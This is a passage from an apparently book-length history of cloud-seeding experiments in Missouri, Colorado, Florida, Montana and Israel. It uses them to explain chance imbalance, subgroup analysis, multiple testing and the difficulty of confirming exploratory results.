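The early-morning difference could have arisen by chance. Suppose that 20 of 200 days bring big storms with 30 mm of rain each, the other 180 bring 2 mm each, and 100 days are chosen at random for seeding. Each group gets ten storms on average, but in about one trial in eight, the seeded group gets seven or fewer. If it gets seven and the unseeded group gets 13, the seeded days average 4.0 mm and the unseeded days 5.6 mm, so seeding appears to have reduced rainfall by 30% even though it had no effect.

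The assignment could also have been faulty, and Neyman still held in 1979 that there must have been some difficulty with it. The field staff kept the envelopes, and the project's pilots would probably have heard radio forecasts of large storms. If each group had ten stormy days, and someone who knew the assignments cancelled three of those meant for seeding, seeding would appear to have reduced rainfall by about 16%.

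Neyman also listed departures from the eligibility rules. Braham wrote in his final report that the wind "must" lie within the stated range, but the staff had included several days that narrowly missed the criteria. In difficult cases they relied on the "best judgment" of the meteorologist in charge. Critics counted 30 days that seemed eligible but were left out of the trial, and 22 that seemed ineligible but were included.

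Braham gave dates and reasons for the missing days, which included five Sundays, several days when the radar cameras were broken, and a day of rest after the crew had worked 21 days in a row. More importantly, he says that in every case the draw came after all the other decisions about the day. If so, the discretion affected which kind of day the results apply to but favoured neither treatment. The same discretion would be very damaging if the staff could learn or guess the assignment first.

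Braham also argued that the evidence of a bad draw itself came from searching. The Berkeley group had defined the E-days after the trial and had examined several related measures of rain in eight cells. A critic who checks enough background quantities will find a significant difference even if the draw was fair, just as a researcher who tests enough outcomes will find an apparent effect.

This objection weakens the Berkeley finding but doesn't refute it. If "highly significant" meant the 1% level, as it usually does, eight independent cells would produce at least one such result by chance only about 8% of the time, and there were two. Neighbouring cells share storms, so the second result adds less evidence than the first. The selection of E-days is harder to allow for, but the apparent losses were concentrated on those days, so they were the right days to check for an earlier difference.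 There is fairly good evidence that the seeded E-days were drier from the start, but it doesn't show that anyone tampered with the draw, since bad luck would produce the same pattern.

Braham and his critics agreed more than their tone suggests. Both thought that the seeded days might have been naturally drier. Braham believed that comparing the plume with the rest of the circle corrected for this. Neyman rejected the rest of the circle as a control because it also had less rain on seeded days. But a sound control area would also have had less rain if those days were naturally drier, so this fact alone doesn't show that the correction fails. It fails if seeding affected the control area, or if the natural shortage of storms was worse under the plume than elsewhere.

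Neyman's warning that any conclusion from Whitetop needed extreme caution was nevertheless influential. According to Braham, nearly every later meteorological review of cloud seeding quoted the group's views, and many people took them as enough reason to disregard the evidence of a loss of rainfall.

### The debate of March 1979

The *Journal of the American Statistical Association* printed Braham's article in March 1979 with comments from statisticians and meteorologists. Several of their disagreements were about more than the Missouri experiment.

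Many days bring no rain, and a few bring enormous amounts. Neyman pointed out that seeding could change the chance of rain and the amount on rainy days in opposite directions. If seeding raised the chance of rain from 50% to 60% but reduced the average on a wet day from 12 mm to 10 mm, the average over all days would remain 6 mm. A test comparing those overall averages would find no effect, although seeding had changed both how often it rained and how much fell on wet days. A test for any change in the distribution might detect the effect, but a farmer could then wrongly take a significant result to mean that seeding had increased total rainfall.

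Dawkins and Scott used a test designed for these two kinds of change and reported that, in simulations, it was more powerful than Braham's methods. That would explain why they found more significant results in the same data. But a more powerful test does not correct for an unlucky random assignment. If the seeded days would have been drier even without seeding, the test will detect that difference more reliably too.

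Neyman also accused Braham of stating his hypotheses late. Braham's 1979 article presented Whitetop as a test of whether seeding changed the chance or amount of rain. But in 1966 Braham had told a Senate committee that the main scientific problem was to find the conditions under which modest increases might occur. Neyman also noted that the project's final report had given priority to "air mass" clouds, which form within a single body of air rather than along a weather front. The 1979 article did not mention this distinction. Yet the apparent loss of rain on air-mass days was about 43% over the whole region, while frontal days showed some signs of a modest increase.

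Braham replied that the distinction meant little for a whole day's rain over such a large area. The original 1958 proposal had also included a warning that overseeding might reduce rain, so the idea of a loss predated the results. But neither the proposal nor the two hypotheses specified a primary outcome, the result that would decide the matter. The team could use gauges or radar, and could look at the hours during seeding or after it. The two sides therefore chose different comparisons, each picking the one that seemed most sensible to them.

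Flueck responded by calling Whitetop an exploratory experiment. In exploratory work, researchers are looking for a hypothesis, so they may search the data and even change the design as they go, provided they report what they did. A confirmatory experiment uses new data to test a hypothesis fixed in advance, and allows no such changes. One project can do both if it keeps the two parts separate. By this standard, Braham's table of cloud heights was a respectable result. It suggested that seeding helps clouds of medium height and harms tall ones, a specific claim that a second trial could test.

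Statisticians and meteorologists had discussed the distinction at a conference in 1959, but it had hardly influenced the planning of seeding trials when Whitetop began. People therefore treated Whitetop's overall result as conclusive. In a comment on *Field Experimentation in Weather Modification*, Simpson said she found persuasive evidence that seeding had probably reduced rain in the target area across all days combined. She rejected some meteorologists' view that the trial had "failed" because it found no increase.

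The debate was possible only because the data were published, which let the Berkeley group confirm the loss, extend the finding to 180 miles and then cast doubt on it, all within a few years. Publication also gave them many chances to find patterns that were not there. Braham observed that randomized trials had attracted more of this searching than commercial projects had, partly because their data were easier to get. The lighter scrutiny of commercial projects is not evidence that their results were sounder, because nobody could examine them as closely.

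By 1979 nobody had repeated Whitetop. Braham thought a repeat was needed to establish the facts, but hesitated to urge a trial that might take rain from a region that needed it. Flueck suggested seeding some clouds where the first trial pointed to a loss and others where it pointed to a gain, in proportions that might keep the total rainfall steady. Another proposal was to leave out the clouds that seemed likely to lose rain, which would put farmers at less risk but leave the alleged harm untested. The ethical objection to a second trial depended on the disputed finding that seeding had reduced rainfall. If the seeded days had been drier only by chance, a second trial would have harmed nobody, but it was hard to find that out without running one.

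### "Every storm is different"

Congress had meanwhile asked for a review of the whole field. The Weather Modification Advisory Board, which included Braham, delivered a two-volume report. The board's Statistical Task Force (David Brillinger, Lyle Jones and John Tukey) wrote the second volume in 1978. Braham says the volume dealt entirely with statistical issues and included a critique of nine recent seeding projects.

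Many seeders drew a different lesson from the report. Vincent Schaefer, whose freezer experiments had started the field, read it as strong evidence that seeding worked and asked why anyone still wanted random assignment. In *How Much Is Enough!*, he argued that random assignment might make sense if storms were reasonably similar. Since every storm was different, he saw no hope that it would produce data that would satisfy the doubters.

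Schaefer preferred to watch what happened after a sudden release of seeding material. He had led eleven winter expeditions to Yellowstone, where his teams turned supercooled cloud to ice in hundreds of trials. They could predict, to within a minute or two, when the ice crystals would arrive several kilometres away. The seeding failed only when the air was within a few degrees of freezing or colder than −40 °C.

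Schaefer was right that such observations show more about the early steps than rainfall totals do. But the clouds at Yellowstone were unusually rich in supercooled water and sat under a layer of still air, which made the change easy to see. They resembled the flat cloud layers in which early experimenters had seen the effect of seeding without needing statistics. Watching a Missouri thunderstorm turn to ice would not show how much rain it would have produced without seeding.

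The variety of storms is also why researchers choose at random which ones to seed. Storms differ in ways that nobody can fully measure, and chance is the only method that doesn't depend on knowing which differences matter. If all storms were alike, researchers could seed one, leave the next alone and compare them. This variety also means that trials have to run longer.

Braham reports a more moderate objection from other scientists, who thought researchers should understand the clouds well enough to choose the right units and hypotheses before starting long confirmatory trials. Whitetop gives this view some support. Its planners learned only during the project that many local clouds already had ample ice. They also found that the smoke, released not far below the clouds, mixed vertically much more slowly than expected and was barely detectable at the ground 30 to 40 miles away. However, researchers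 can randomize exploratory work too, and without randomization Braham's team would have had even less idea whether seeding had anything to do with the low rainfall on seeded days.

### What random assignment guarantees

If seeding has no effect, a proper test based on random assignment will give a significant result at the 5% level in at most about 5% of trials. This holds however storms behave, even if nobody understands them. But this limit applies to the test over many uses, and doesn't guarantee that the two groups in a particular trial are alike. With enough weather measurements, some will almost certainly differ between the groups.

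Unlucky random draws produce the 5% of false alarms that a significance test already allows for. But once analysts learn that a particular draw gave the seeded group drier mornings, the overall error rate does little to reassure them, because they have good reason to think that this trial is one of the misleading ones.

Planners can reduce the risk beforehand by pairing similar days, as in Arizona, or by grouping days by forecast and randomizing separately within each group. If all the units are available at the start, planners can also reject any random assignment that leaves the treatment and control groups too different, provided they calculate the p-value from the acceptable assignments alone. This is difficult with weather, because the days arrive one at a time, but feasible with a set of AI models. Planners can also name control variates before the trial and use them to adjust for any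 remaining imbalance. If Braham's team had named early-morning upwind rain in 1960, the analysts could have adjusted for it without a dispute over how they had found it.

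## Subgroup findings and second trials in Colorado, Florida and Montana, 1960–1993

Nobody repeated Whitetop to find out whether seeding really helped clouds of medium height. Researchers in Colorado found a similar pattern, with seeding seeming to work in only one kind of weather, and they did repeat their trial. The second trial appeared to confirm the first, and the federal government paid for a much larger project because of this result. By the end of the 1970s, the original researchers had withdrawn their results.

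### More snow on warm days

Lewis Grant of Colorado State University led the trials at Climax, high in the Rockies, where winter winds push moist air up the slopes and form a layer of cloud. His team burned small amounts of silver iodide in generators on the ground and randomly chose which 24-hour periods to seed. Climax I ran from 1960 to 1965, and Climax II repeated it from 1965 to 1970. Another trial, at Wolf Creek Pass in south-west Colorado, randomly assigned whole winters.

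The average gain in the first trial was a modest 10 to 15%, according to Colorado Central Magazine, which spoke to Grant. The researchers also sorted the days by temperature at the 500 hPa level, about 5.5 km up, where air pressure is roughly half its sea-level value. When the air there was warmer than about −20 °C, seeded days seemed to have far more snow. In *Cloud Seeding History*, Art Rangno puts the gains reported from Climax I on these warmer days at 50 to 100%, and says that Climax II and Wolf Creek Pass also showed large, statistically significant gains in the same conditions. Rangno worked as a forecaster on the later federal project and then spent decades disputing the Colorado results, so his account comes from one side of the argument.

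Seeding can have a modest average effect and still have a large effect in one subgroup. If warm days brought a fifth of the snow and seeding added 60% on those days, total snowfall would rise by 12% even if seeding did nothing on other days. A water district could then seed only on warm days and get the whole benefit.

### Why warm days seemed to make sense

The researchers also had a physical explanation. They believed the tops of winter clouds at Climax usually lay near the 500 hPa level, so warm air at that height meant warm cloud tops. In 1968 they reported that clouds with tops warmer than −20 °C had too few natural ice-forming particles to produce snow efficiently. Silver iodide would supply the missing particles, but seeding would add little to colder clouds, which already had plenty.

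Other observations seemed to support this. On unseeded days, the amount of snow dropped sharply as the 500 hPa temperature rose above −20 °C, as one would expect if warm clouds lacked ice, but on seeded days the amount of snow kept increasing. Seeding also seemed to make snow fall for longer but not more heavily, which was consistent with the small doses from the ground generators. The researchers inferred that a thick layer of cloud was present before and after each natural snowfall, and that seeding had made this cloud produce snow.

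According to Rangno, nobody questioned these foundations at the planning conferences for the federal project, because everything fit together so well. But most of the supporting observations came from the same random draw as the gain. If chance had put several long, heavy storms among the seeded warm days, those days would have had more snow and the unseeded warm days less. The extra snow would also have come from longer storms. Only the measurements of ice-forming particles were independent evidence. Anyone with a suitable aircraft could have checked for natural ice without seeding.

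A panel of the National Academy of Sciences endorsed the result in 1973, writing in a passage quoted by Rangno that the Climax work had demonstrated that "precipitation can be substantially increased and on a determinate basis". The panel had good grounds by the standards of the time, since the result was supported by a randomized trial, an apparently successful repeat and a plausible mechanism, and almost no other seeding result had all three.

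### The Colorado River Basin Pilot Project

In June 1968 the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that supplies much of the West's water, gave Colorado State University and its consultants $468,000 to design a project that would show seeding worked well enough for routine use. Climax II and Wolf Creek Pass still had two winters to run. Rangno thinks the grant put enormous pressure on the university to make both trials successful. Whether or not it did, the people running the repeat now had a larger project that depended on its result.

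The Colorado River Basin Pilot Project ran from 1970 to 1975 over about 3,100 square kilometres of the San Juan Mountains. It used up to 87 recording gauges, as well as radars, remotely operated generators and weather stations above the tree line. An independent contractor measured the precipitation without knowing which days the crews had seeded. The sponsors were confident enough to fund a separate million-dollar study of the ecological effects of the extra snow they expected.

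The project did not reproduce the Climax gains. One difficulty was that forecasters had to judge the weather for a full 24-hour unit in advance, and conditions in the San Juans often changed within hours. As a result, crews seeded many clouds that were unsuitable under the Climax hypothesis. Evaluators later divided the days into six-hour periods and found encouraging signs in the clouds that seemed most suitable. Braham, who had run Whitetop, cited these signs as confirmation of the hypothesis.

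Paul Mielke, the statistician on the Climax trials, was more cautious. In a comment on Braham's 1979 article, he pointed out that a true repeat of Climax would have kept the 24-hour unit and the split by 500 hPa temperature. The six-hour periods were a new analysis, and Mielke wanted that repeated too. He also doubted whether operators could seed a favourable six hours without silver iodide spilling over into neighbouring unfavourable hours.

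The pilot project's better instruments also exposed a problem with the temperature measure. Mielke cited work from 1978 in which the 500 hPa temperature correlated poorly with the estimated cloud-top temperature. The Climax team had no detailed readings of its own and had interpolated from National Weather Service balloons, launched every twelve hours from distant stations. Rangno says that any forecaster in the region could have told the planners that cloud tops did not stay near the 500 hPa level. Late in the pilot project, research aircraft detected far more natural ice in clouds with warm tops than the 1968 report had indicated, so most of these clouds did not need seeding.

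### How the Climax result came apart

In November 1975, Rangno told the *Durango Herald* that he was going to reanalyse the university's trials, and the experimenters began another review of their own. They made station-by-station maps comparing snowfall on seeded and unseeded days across the western half of Colorado. Mielke explained in his comment that the maps showed the warm-day gains at Climax were part of a region-wide pattern, with heavier snow on seeded days even in places the silver iodide was not meant to reach.

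The Berkeley group had made much the same check in Missouri, with the opposite result. The random draw seemed to have given the seeded days too little rain in Missouri and too much snow at Climax. Mielke concluded that at least part of the reported gain was a false positive caused by natural differences between the two groups of days. Others in the field had often suspected bad luck when a trial failed, but he noted that hardly anyone had suspected good luck when one succeeded.

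At a conference in Banff in October 1979, the experimenters verbally withdrew the results of both Climax trials. At the same meeting, Rangno argued that the Wolf Creek Pass trial had also benefited from a lucky draw. This is easy to believe because the trial assigned whole winters to be seeded or unseeded. Three of the six winters were seeded, so there were only 20 possible draws, and the most favourable one had a 1 in 20 chance of coming up, however many days or gauges each winter contained.

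Luck is a less satisfying explanation for Climax II. The warm category came out of Climax I, so the first trial cannot count as a test of it. But the category was already defined when Climax II started, so if seeding had no effect, a significant gain at the usual threshold should have appeared in only about one trial in 40. Climax II may have been that one, but it is also reasonable to ask whether something had gone wrong with the data.

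Rangno worked on this question with Peter Hobbs of the University of Washington. Their *A reevaluation of the climax cloud seeding experiments using NOAA published data* (1987) compared the records for a station near the centre of the target with the values published by NOAA, and found significant differences. According to Rangno, most of the errors favoured the seeded days in the warm category, and correcting them removed the gain from Climax II. In this later account, the second trial only appeared to have had a lucky draw, because of mistakes in assigning storms to days.

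*Further Analyses of the Climax Cloud-Seeding Experiments* (Rangno and Hobbs, 1993) reexamined the first trial, Climax I. The team had chosen its control stations about halfway through the trial, when it could already see the early results. Rangno and Hobbs found no effect of seeding after that point, as one would expect if the choice of controls had created the apparent gain. An analyst can pick stations that happened to be dry on the seeded days so far, but cannot choose how dry they will be on later ones.

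They also argued that the team had carried out the random assignment badly, which distorted the apparent link between cloud-top temperature and the 500 hPa temperature on the control days. The team's method of matching balloon readings to days had favoured widespread storms with very high tops rather than the low mountain clouds the team wanted to study. Rangno and Hobbs also calculated that silver iodide from the ground generators was unlikely to have affected snow at Climax when the wind blew from the south-west, the conditions in which seeding had seemed to work best.

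The experimenters did not give up after Banff. Mielke, Grant and colleagues published a new statistical reanalysis of both trials in 1981, and the exchange with Rangno and Hobbs lasted until 1995. Mielke himself had described in 1979 how hard it would be to rescue the result. Few control stations were at a similar elevation, and seeding might have contaminated even those. Sorting the storms by more detailed weather conditions would leave so few in each group that the analysts would have to pool the two trials and lose the comparison between the original and the repeat, which had been the programme's best feature.

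Half of one trial contains few warm days, so finding no effect after the controls were fixed is weak evidence against a gain of 10%, though better evidence against a doubling. The region-wide pattern is harder to dismiss, particularly since the experimenters found it themselves. Rangno says that by 1995 most scientists had concluded that seeding had not increased snowfall in any of the university's trials. A safer conclusion is that the trials provide no good evidence of an increase, since they could not have ruled out a small one.

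Rangno blames the long delay partly on peer review and partly on insiders who knew of problems but stayed quiet. He counts himself among them for most of the pilot project. The order of the work also mattered, because the government designed the pilot project before the repeat was complete and before anyone outside the university had analysed its data.

### Ten looks at pure noise

The Colorado researchers may have considered other categories besides the warm one. A researcher with data from a few years of storms can sort them by temperature, wind, moisture or season, and test for an effect in each group. As with testing several outcomes, each additional test raises the chance of a false positive. If seeding does nothing, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 40% with ten independent tests (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 64% with twenty.

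Another problem with splitting a trial into subgroups is that each group has fewer days. The table shows the effect of dividing the five-year trial in the valley example into equal groups, with 100 days per arm in the whole trial and no control variate.

| Number of groups | Days per arm in each group | Chance of at least one false positive | Smallest significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5% | 32% |
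| 2 | 50 | 10% | 48% |
| 5 | 20 | 23% | 86% |
| 10 | 10 | 40% | 140% |

A small subgroup can therefore produce a significant result only if the measured effect is large. If snow at Climax varied as much as rain in the valley, a gain of 50% would be just significant with 47 days per arm, and a gain of 100% with 16. The size of the Climax gains impressed people, but in a small group, the size of a gain doesn't help distinguish a real effect from chance.

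It is also hard to count how many looks a researcher has taken at the data. Four weather measurements, each of which can be high, low or ignored, give 80 possible subgroups. These overlap, so the chance of a false positive is lower than for 80 independent tests, but it is still far above 5%. A researcher can have this problem without running all 80 tests, because glancing at a plot and deciding that the windy days don't look promising also counts as a look.

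One remedy is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests, so that with ten planned subgroups a result has to reach p = 0.005. This keeps the chance of any false positive to 5% at most, but each subgroup then needs about 1.7 times as many days for the same power. Researchers also have to count every test they ran, so the remedy works much better for subgroups listed beforehand. AI researchers who try a safety intervention on ten categories of harmful request, and report the one category that improved, run the same risk of a false positive as the cloud seeding researchers did.

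### The case for subgroups

Researchers should sometimes look at subgroups as well as averages, because silver iodide can help only some clouds, and averaging over all of them hides the effect.

A trial that ignores the differences between clouds loses most of its power. Suppose that seeding adds 30% on a third of days and nothing on the rest. By Lehr's rule, given the valley's variability, a trial confined to the responsive days needs about 230 days per arm. In a trial on all days, the average effect is only a third as large on the log scale, so the trial needs nine times as many days, or about 2,090 per arm. At 40 suitable days a year, the trial on all days would take 105 years and the confined trial 35, even though the confined trial can use only a third of those days. Neither is practical without a good control variate.

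Researchers get this saving only if they can recognise a responsive day before they seed it, and the pilot project's forecasters often couldn't. The measurement that defines the group also has to be taken before the draw or be something that seeding cannot change. Whitetop's groups were defined by the height of radar echoes, which seeding could change.

Researchers should also test whether the effect differs between groups. They often conclude that seeding works only in one group because the gain is significant there and not in another. If warm days show a gain of 40% and cold days a gain of 10%, each with a standard error of 20 percentage points, only the warm-day gain is significant. But the difference between the gains is 30 points, with a standard error of 28, so the data give almost no reason to think that temperature matters.

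Physical reasoning also helps, up to a point. A meteorologist who finds one pattern at p = 0.10 that makes physical sense, and another at p = 0.05 that fits nothing known about clouds, may reasonably pursue the first. But scientists are good at thinking of reasons for the patterns they find. The National Academies' committee described how researchers had repeatedly picked out a favourable part of the data after a trial, proposed a mechanism to explain it, and then failed to verify the mechanism in later experiments. In Israel, for instance, researchers proposed desert dust as the reason seeding seemed to help in one area and not in another. A mechanism counts for much more if it predicts something other than the rainfall result it was invented to explain, and if someone tests that prediction.

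Climax II shows that a second trial does not always settle the matter. It was randomized, used new storms, and tested an existing category for an effect in the direction the researchers had predicted. It would have passed most checklists for a credible subgroup. But it was not independent, because the same team ran both trials, handled the data and stood to gain from the result. Outsiders found the errors seventeen years after the trial ended. Rangno advises water districts to fix the controls before seeding begins, keep the people who measure the snow from knowing the assignments, save the weather forecasts made at the time, and have outside statisticians do the evaluation. These precautions would probably have improved Climax II more than a larger sample.

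### Florida tries to confirm its own result

In Florida, William Woodley, Joanne Simpson and their colleagues at NOAA were testing a more ambitious kind of seeding, intended to make summer clouds grow. They dropped silver iodide flares into the tops of rising clouds, relying, as Stormfury had, on the heat released when water freezes. They expected the clouds to grow taller, last longer, merge with their neighbours and produce more rain. Simpson had already seen individual clouds grow after seeding. The Florida Area Cumulus Experiment tested whether seeding would add rain over an area of about 13,000 square kilometres in the south of the state.

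Its first phase, FACE-1, ran between 1970 and 1976. The experimental unit was a day, and the researchers used radar and rain gauges to estimate rainfall in the six hours after seeding began. They did this for the whole target area and for a "floating target", made up of the treated clouds and any that merged with them. Seeded days had more rain on both measures, and the statistical support was stronger for the floating target.

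The floating target has the advantage of leaving out the many unseeded clouds. But seeding was supposed to make clouds merge. If it did, the floating target would include more clouds on seeded days, and its rainfall could rise even if merging produced no extra rain. The fixed area avoids this problem, and its rainfall is also what matters to a farmer.

Simpson acknowledged that most of the evidence in FACE-1 came from a few "blockbuster" storms. An uneven split of big storms between seeded and unseeded days could have created the gain in rainfall, just as it could have created Whitetop's loss. Seeding might have produced the blockbusters, since it was meant to make clouds larger. But we cannot tell from the data whether it did or whether the random draw put a few extra big storms on seeded days.

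The researchers treated FACE-1 as exploratory. For FACE-2, from 1978 to 1980, they wrote down in advance what results would count as confirmation, and used inert flares on the unseeded days so the crews would not know whether they were seeding. FACE-2 did not confirm the earlier result.

This was a much better way to fail than Colorado's, because the criteria already existed and nobody had to spend fifteen years arguing over which stations the team had chosen. Still, a failed confirmation does not establish that seeding had no effect. Exploratory trials tend to overestimate effects, as small trials do when researchers follow up only the promising ones. If a first trial suggests a gain of 30% and the real gain is 15%, a second trial planned to have 80% power for the larger figure will detect the real one only about a third of the time. Planners should therefore assume a smaller effect than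 the first trial found. That makes the confirmatory trial longer and more expensive, and sponsors may well prefer to leave the question unanswered.

### Testing each step in Montana

Most of these trials measured only the seeding and the rain or snow that followed. When the expected increase did not appear, researchers could not tell which step in between had failed. In its next project, the Bureau of Reclamation tried to avoid this problem by predicting each step beforehand.

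*HIPLEX-1* (Smith, Dennis and colleagues, 1984) describes a trial on small summer clouds in eastern Montana. These clouds often begin to decay before they can rain, so the researchers expected that making ice form earlier would help them produce rain. They had studied the local clouds for several years before settling on this hypothesis. Each experimental unit was a single cloud, between 2 and 8 km across and separate from its neighbours. One aircraft dropped dry ice near the cloud top, while a second flew through the cloud at set times to take measurements.

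The researchers broke the hypothesis into six steps. Mielke, Berry and colleagues (1984) reported the statistical results in a companion paper.

| Predicted step in seeded clouds | When or how the team measured it | Difference between seeded and unseeded clouds |
|---|---|---|
| More ice crystals, about 10 per litre | 2 and 5 minutes after treatment | Clear |
| More crystals with frozen droplets stuck to them | 5 minutes after treatment | Clear |
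| More and larger ice pellets, less liquid water | Mainly 8 minutes after treatment | None obvious |
| Earlier radar echoes | Radar | None obvious |
| Earlier and heavier precipitation below the cloud | Aircraft and radar | None obvious |
| More rain on the ground | Not measured | Unknown |

The team left out the last measurement because the clouds were so small that no affordable network of gauges would have caught their rain. HIPLEX-1 therefore relied on a series of surrogate outcomes, arranged in the order they were supposed to happen. An increase in ice crystals alone would have looked like a success in the 1940s, but in HIPLEX-1 it was the first of six predictions.

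The researchers also decided beforehand which clouds should respond best. *The Design of HIPLEX-1* (1979) explains that they had no strong control variate for predicting what an individual cloud would do, so they planned to divide the clouds into types before treatment, each with its own random sequence. Smith and colleagues expected the clearest effect in clouds with fairly warm tops and weak or moderate updrafts, which were unlikely to rain by themselves. They expected effects to be hardest to detect in clouds with colder tops or stronger updrafts. This is also a subgroup analysis, but the researchers named the groups and said where the effect should be in advance, and they measured the clouds before seeding.

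They took unusual care to keep the crews from knowing whether they were seeding a cloud. The seeding aircraft carried two identical dispensers, both full of dry ice. Before each flight, someone who took no further part disabled one of them at random. Once the crew had chosen a cloud, the radar site told them which dispenser to switch on. Both made the same noises. Temperature sensors in the chutes later showed whether any dry ice had come out.

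Even so, Smith and colleagues report that some participants guessed the treatments better than chance. In 1979 the researchers had assigned clouds of each type in pairs, one seeded and one not, so anyone who correctly guessed the treatment of the first cloud, perhaps from the amount of ice in it, knew what would happen to the second. For 1980 the team switched to blocks of four or six clouds and chose the block size at random, which kept the numbers balanced but made the next assignment much harder to predict. Pairing had protected the Arizona trial from an uneven split, but it works less well when staff can guess the treatment and still have some choice over which cloud comes next.

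The analysis had similar safeguards. An analyst who had never visited the field site decided which radar echoes belonged to each cloud. She received extra data with coded dates, so she didn't know which clouds were in the trial or which ones the crew had seeded. Where an aircraft found no ice particles large enough to count, Smith and colleagues had to enter some value for their average size. Entering zero would have exaggerated the difference if seeded clouds had particles just above the 0.6 mm minimum and unseeded clouds had particles just below it. They entered 0.6 mm instead, accepting that this might hide part of a real effect.

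The team had to restart the trial in 1979 after finding faults in its procedures, and its rule for using radar data left too many clouds with a rainfall of zero. The team also changed the order of three measurements after the evaluation had begun, which mattered because the analysts added the measurements to a joint test one at a time. The new order made more physical sense, since falling ice should use up the water and therefore come first. But the researchers admitted that the change was not "above statistical suspicion" and defended it only on the grounds that the trial was exploratory. Because they reported the change, readers could judge it for themselves. Smith and colleagues also found errors when two people calculated the same quantities independently, and they recommended running at least one case through the complete analysis before starting a trial.

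The main weakness was the small number of clouds. Simulations had suggested that the team would need 50 to 150, and it expected to find 30 to 45 each summer. According to Smith and colleagues, the team got 12 in 1979 and 8 in 1980, when the summer was very dry. Another project then displaced HIPLEX-1 for a year, and the money ran out. Only seven of the 20 clouds were the type the researchers had developed their hypothesis for.

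Mielke, Berry and colleagues wrote that the absence of obvious differences after the first five minutes could be due to the lack of a seeding effect, mistakes in the physical hypothesis or the small sample. Because the crews had followed each cloud closely, researchers could also examine individual cases. Precipitation developed as expected in only four of the 12 seeded clouds. In many of the clouds, dry air mixed in and the liquid water disappeared quickly, so the new ice crystals had little water to grow from.

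A chain of steps can easily produce such a low success rate, even when each step looks reliable on its own. If each of five steps works in 80% of the clouds that reach it, only 33% of clouds complete all five. This partly explains why people who had watched clouds turn to ice were so often disappointed by the rainfall they measured.

Twelve seeded clouds are too few to estimate how often each step fails. But HIPLEX-1 left meteorologists with a specific question they could study without seeding, which was how long supercooled water lasts in small Montana clouds. The Colorado pilot project had cost far more and run for five winters before measurements from its aircraft showed that the clouds already had plenty of ice.

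## Israel's four experiments and the end of its seeding programme, 1961–2023

While the results from Colorado and Florida were failing to hold up, Israel seemed to be the exception. Two randomized trials there had reported significant gains, and from 1975 aircraft seeded clouds over the north of the country every winter. In 1982 *Science* ran an article called "Cloud seeding: one success in 35 years". Levin recalls in *Past and Future of cloud seeding experiments in Israel* that for many years people considered the Israeli trials a unique success. In 2021, after two more trials and a long dispute, Israel's Water Authority announced that it had stopped seeding.

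Israel gets its rain from winter storms that bring clouds from the Mediterranean. Gagin and Neumann, who led the early trials, believed these clouds held too few ice crystals to rain efficiently and had droplets too small to merge readily into raindrops. If so, seeding with silver iodide could supply the missing ice.

### A gain of 15% and an attempt to confirm it

The first trial, Israel 1, ran from February 1961 to April 1967 and included 364 days. It had a crossover design with two target areas, one in the north and one in the middle of the country, and a neutral zone between them. Chance decided each day which of the two the aircraft would seed, so each area served as the control for the other. The analysts estimated the effect with a root double ratio:

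RDR = √[(N₁ / N₂) × (M₂ / M₁)]

Here N₁ and M₁ are average rainfall in the north and the middle on days when aircraft seeded the north, and N₂ and M₂ are the averages on days when they seeded the middle. If the days assigned to the north happened to be 20% wetter over the whole country, N₁ and M₁ would both be 20% higher, and the excess would cancel.

The estimated gain was 15% (p = 0.009). According to Benjamini and colleagues, the largest gain, 22%, was in a part of the northern area stretching from near the coast to about 10 km from the Sea of Galilee.

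Israel 2 was meant to confirm this. It ran from 1969 to 1975, included 388 days, and kept the crossover design. The planners moved the northern flight line inland and extended the second area southwards, so researchers usually call that area the south. The northern target now included the land that drains into the Sea of Galilee, a major source of the country's water. A strip of coast upwind of the aircraft could serve as a control, which let analysts evaluate the north by itself with an ordinary double ratio.

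They did so and found a gain of 13% with a p-value of 0.028. Routine seeding of the north had begun in November 1975, six years before Gagin and Neumann published their final analysis.

*The second Israeli rainfall stimulation experiment* (Gabriel and Rosenfeld, 1990) was the first published analysis of both areas. It showed that the gain in the north came with an equally strong apparent loss in the south, where the double ratio was about 0.85. Combining the two areas gives √(1.13 × 0.85), or 0.98, so the crossover comparison that was meant to confirm Israel 1 had found no effect.

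The analysts had good reason to be interested in the north, because water was worth more there and they had added a control strip to study it. But a trial with two areas has two chances of showing a significant gain, and readers of the earlier papers could not allow for this because they saw only the area with the good result. Readers have the same problem when a developer tests a safety intervention on two models and reports only the one that improved.

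Gabriel had done the statistics for Israel 1, so he was not an outsider trying to discredit the programme. He and Rosenfeld divided the data in various ways but could not decide between three explanations: seeding increased rain in the north and reduced it in the south, seeding increased rain in the north and the loss in the south was due to chance, or both the gain and the loss were due to chance.

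### The desert-dust hypothesis

Two years later Rosenfeld proposed a physical reason for the difference. Storms in Israel often carry desert dust, which can help ice and raindrops form. On dusty days the dust would already have seeded the clouds, so silver iodide would add nothing. The south is closer to the desert, so seeding should do less there.

Rosenfeld and Farbstein (1992), in *Possible influence of desert dust on seedability of clouds in Israel*, sorted the days by whether observers had recorded dust haze. In the north, Israel 2 showed a 26% gain in rainfall on the 202 dust-free days and no effect on the 182 dusty ones.

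Any division of the days that put the whole 13% average gain in about half of them would also have produced a gain of about 26% in that half. Judging by the p-value for the north, the gap between the dusty and dust-free days was only about two standard errors. Researchers had also tried other divisions, and had found an especially strong gain when cloud tops were between −20 °C and −15 °C. A valid p-value for the dust result would have to account for all of these attempts.

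The hypothesis has an advantage over many post hoc subgroups because silver iodide cannot create dust haze, so seeding could not have moved days from one group to the other, as it may have done at Whitetop. The hypothesis also predicts that other data will show better results on dust-free days, and Rosenfeld and Farbstein found some sign of this in the south. Based on the southern half of Israel 2 and a new trial, Israel 3, the estimated effects there were 16% more positive on dust-free days than on dusty ones.

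Israel 3, a randomized trial of seeding in the south alone, ran from 1975 to 1995 and found no benefit. This fits both the dust hypothesis and the simpler idea that seeding had no effect anywhere. The dust hypothesis is also hard to reconcile with Israel 1, where the gain came mostly from the middle of the country. If dust makes seeding useless there, something other than seeding must have produced much of the result that started the programme.

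### Rain where nobody had seeded

Arthur Rangno and Peter Hobbs, who had already found serious flaws in the Climax trials, re-examined Israel's trials in *A New Look at the Israeli Cloud Seeding Experiments* (1995). They checked, as others had in Missouri and Colorado, whether seeded days had also been unusual in places that seeding should not have affected, and found that they had. In Israel 1, apparent gains in rainfall showed up in the neutral zone between the targets, on the coast only a few kilometres downwind of the aircraft, and in parts of Lebanon, Syria and Jordan.

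A defender of seeding could argue that silver iodide drifted downwind into Jordan. This argument is harder to make for Lebanon, and the silver iodide would have had very little time to make rain on the coast.

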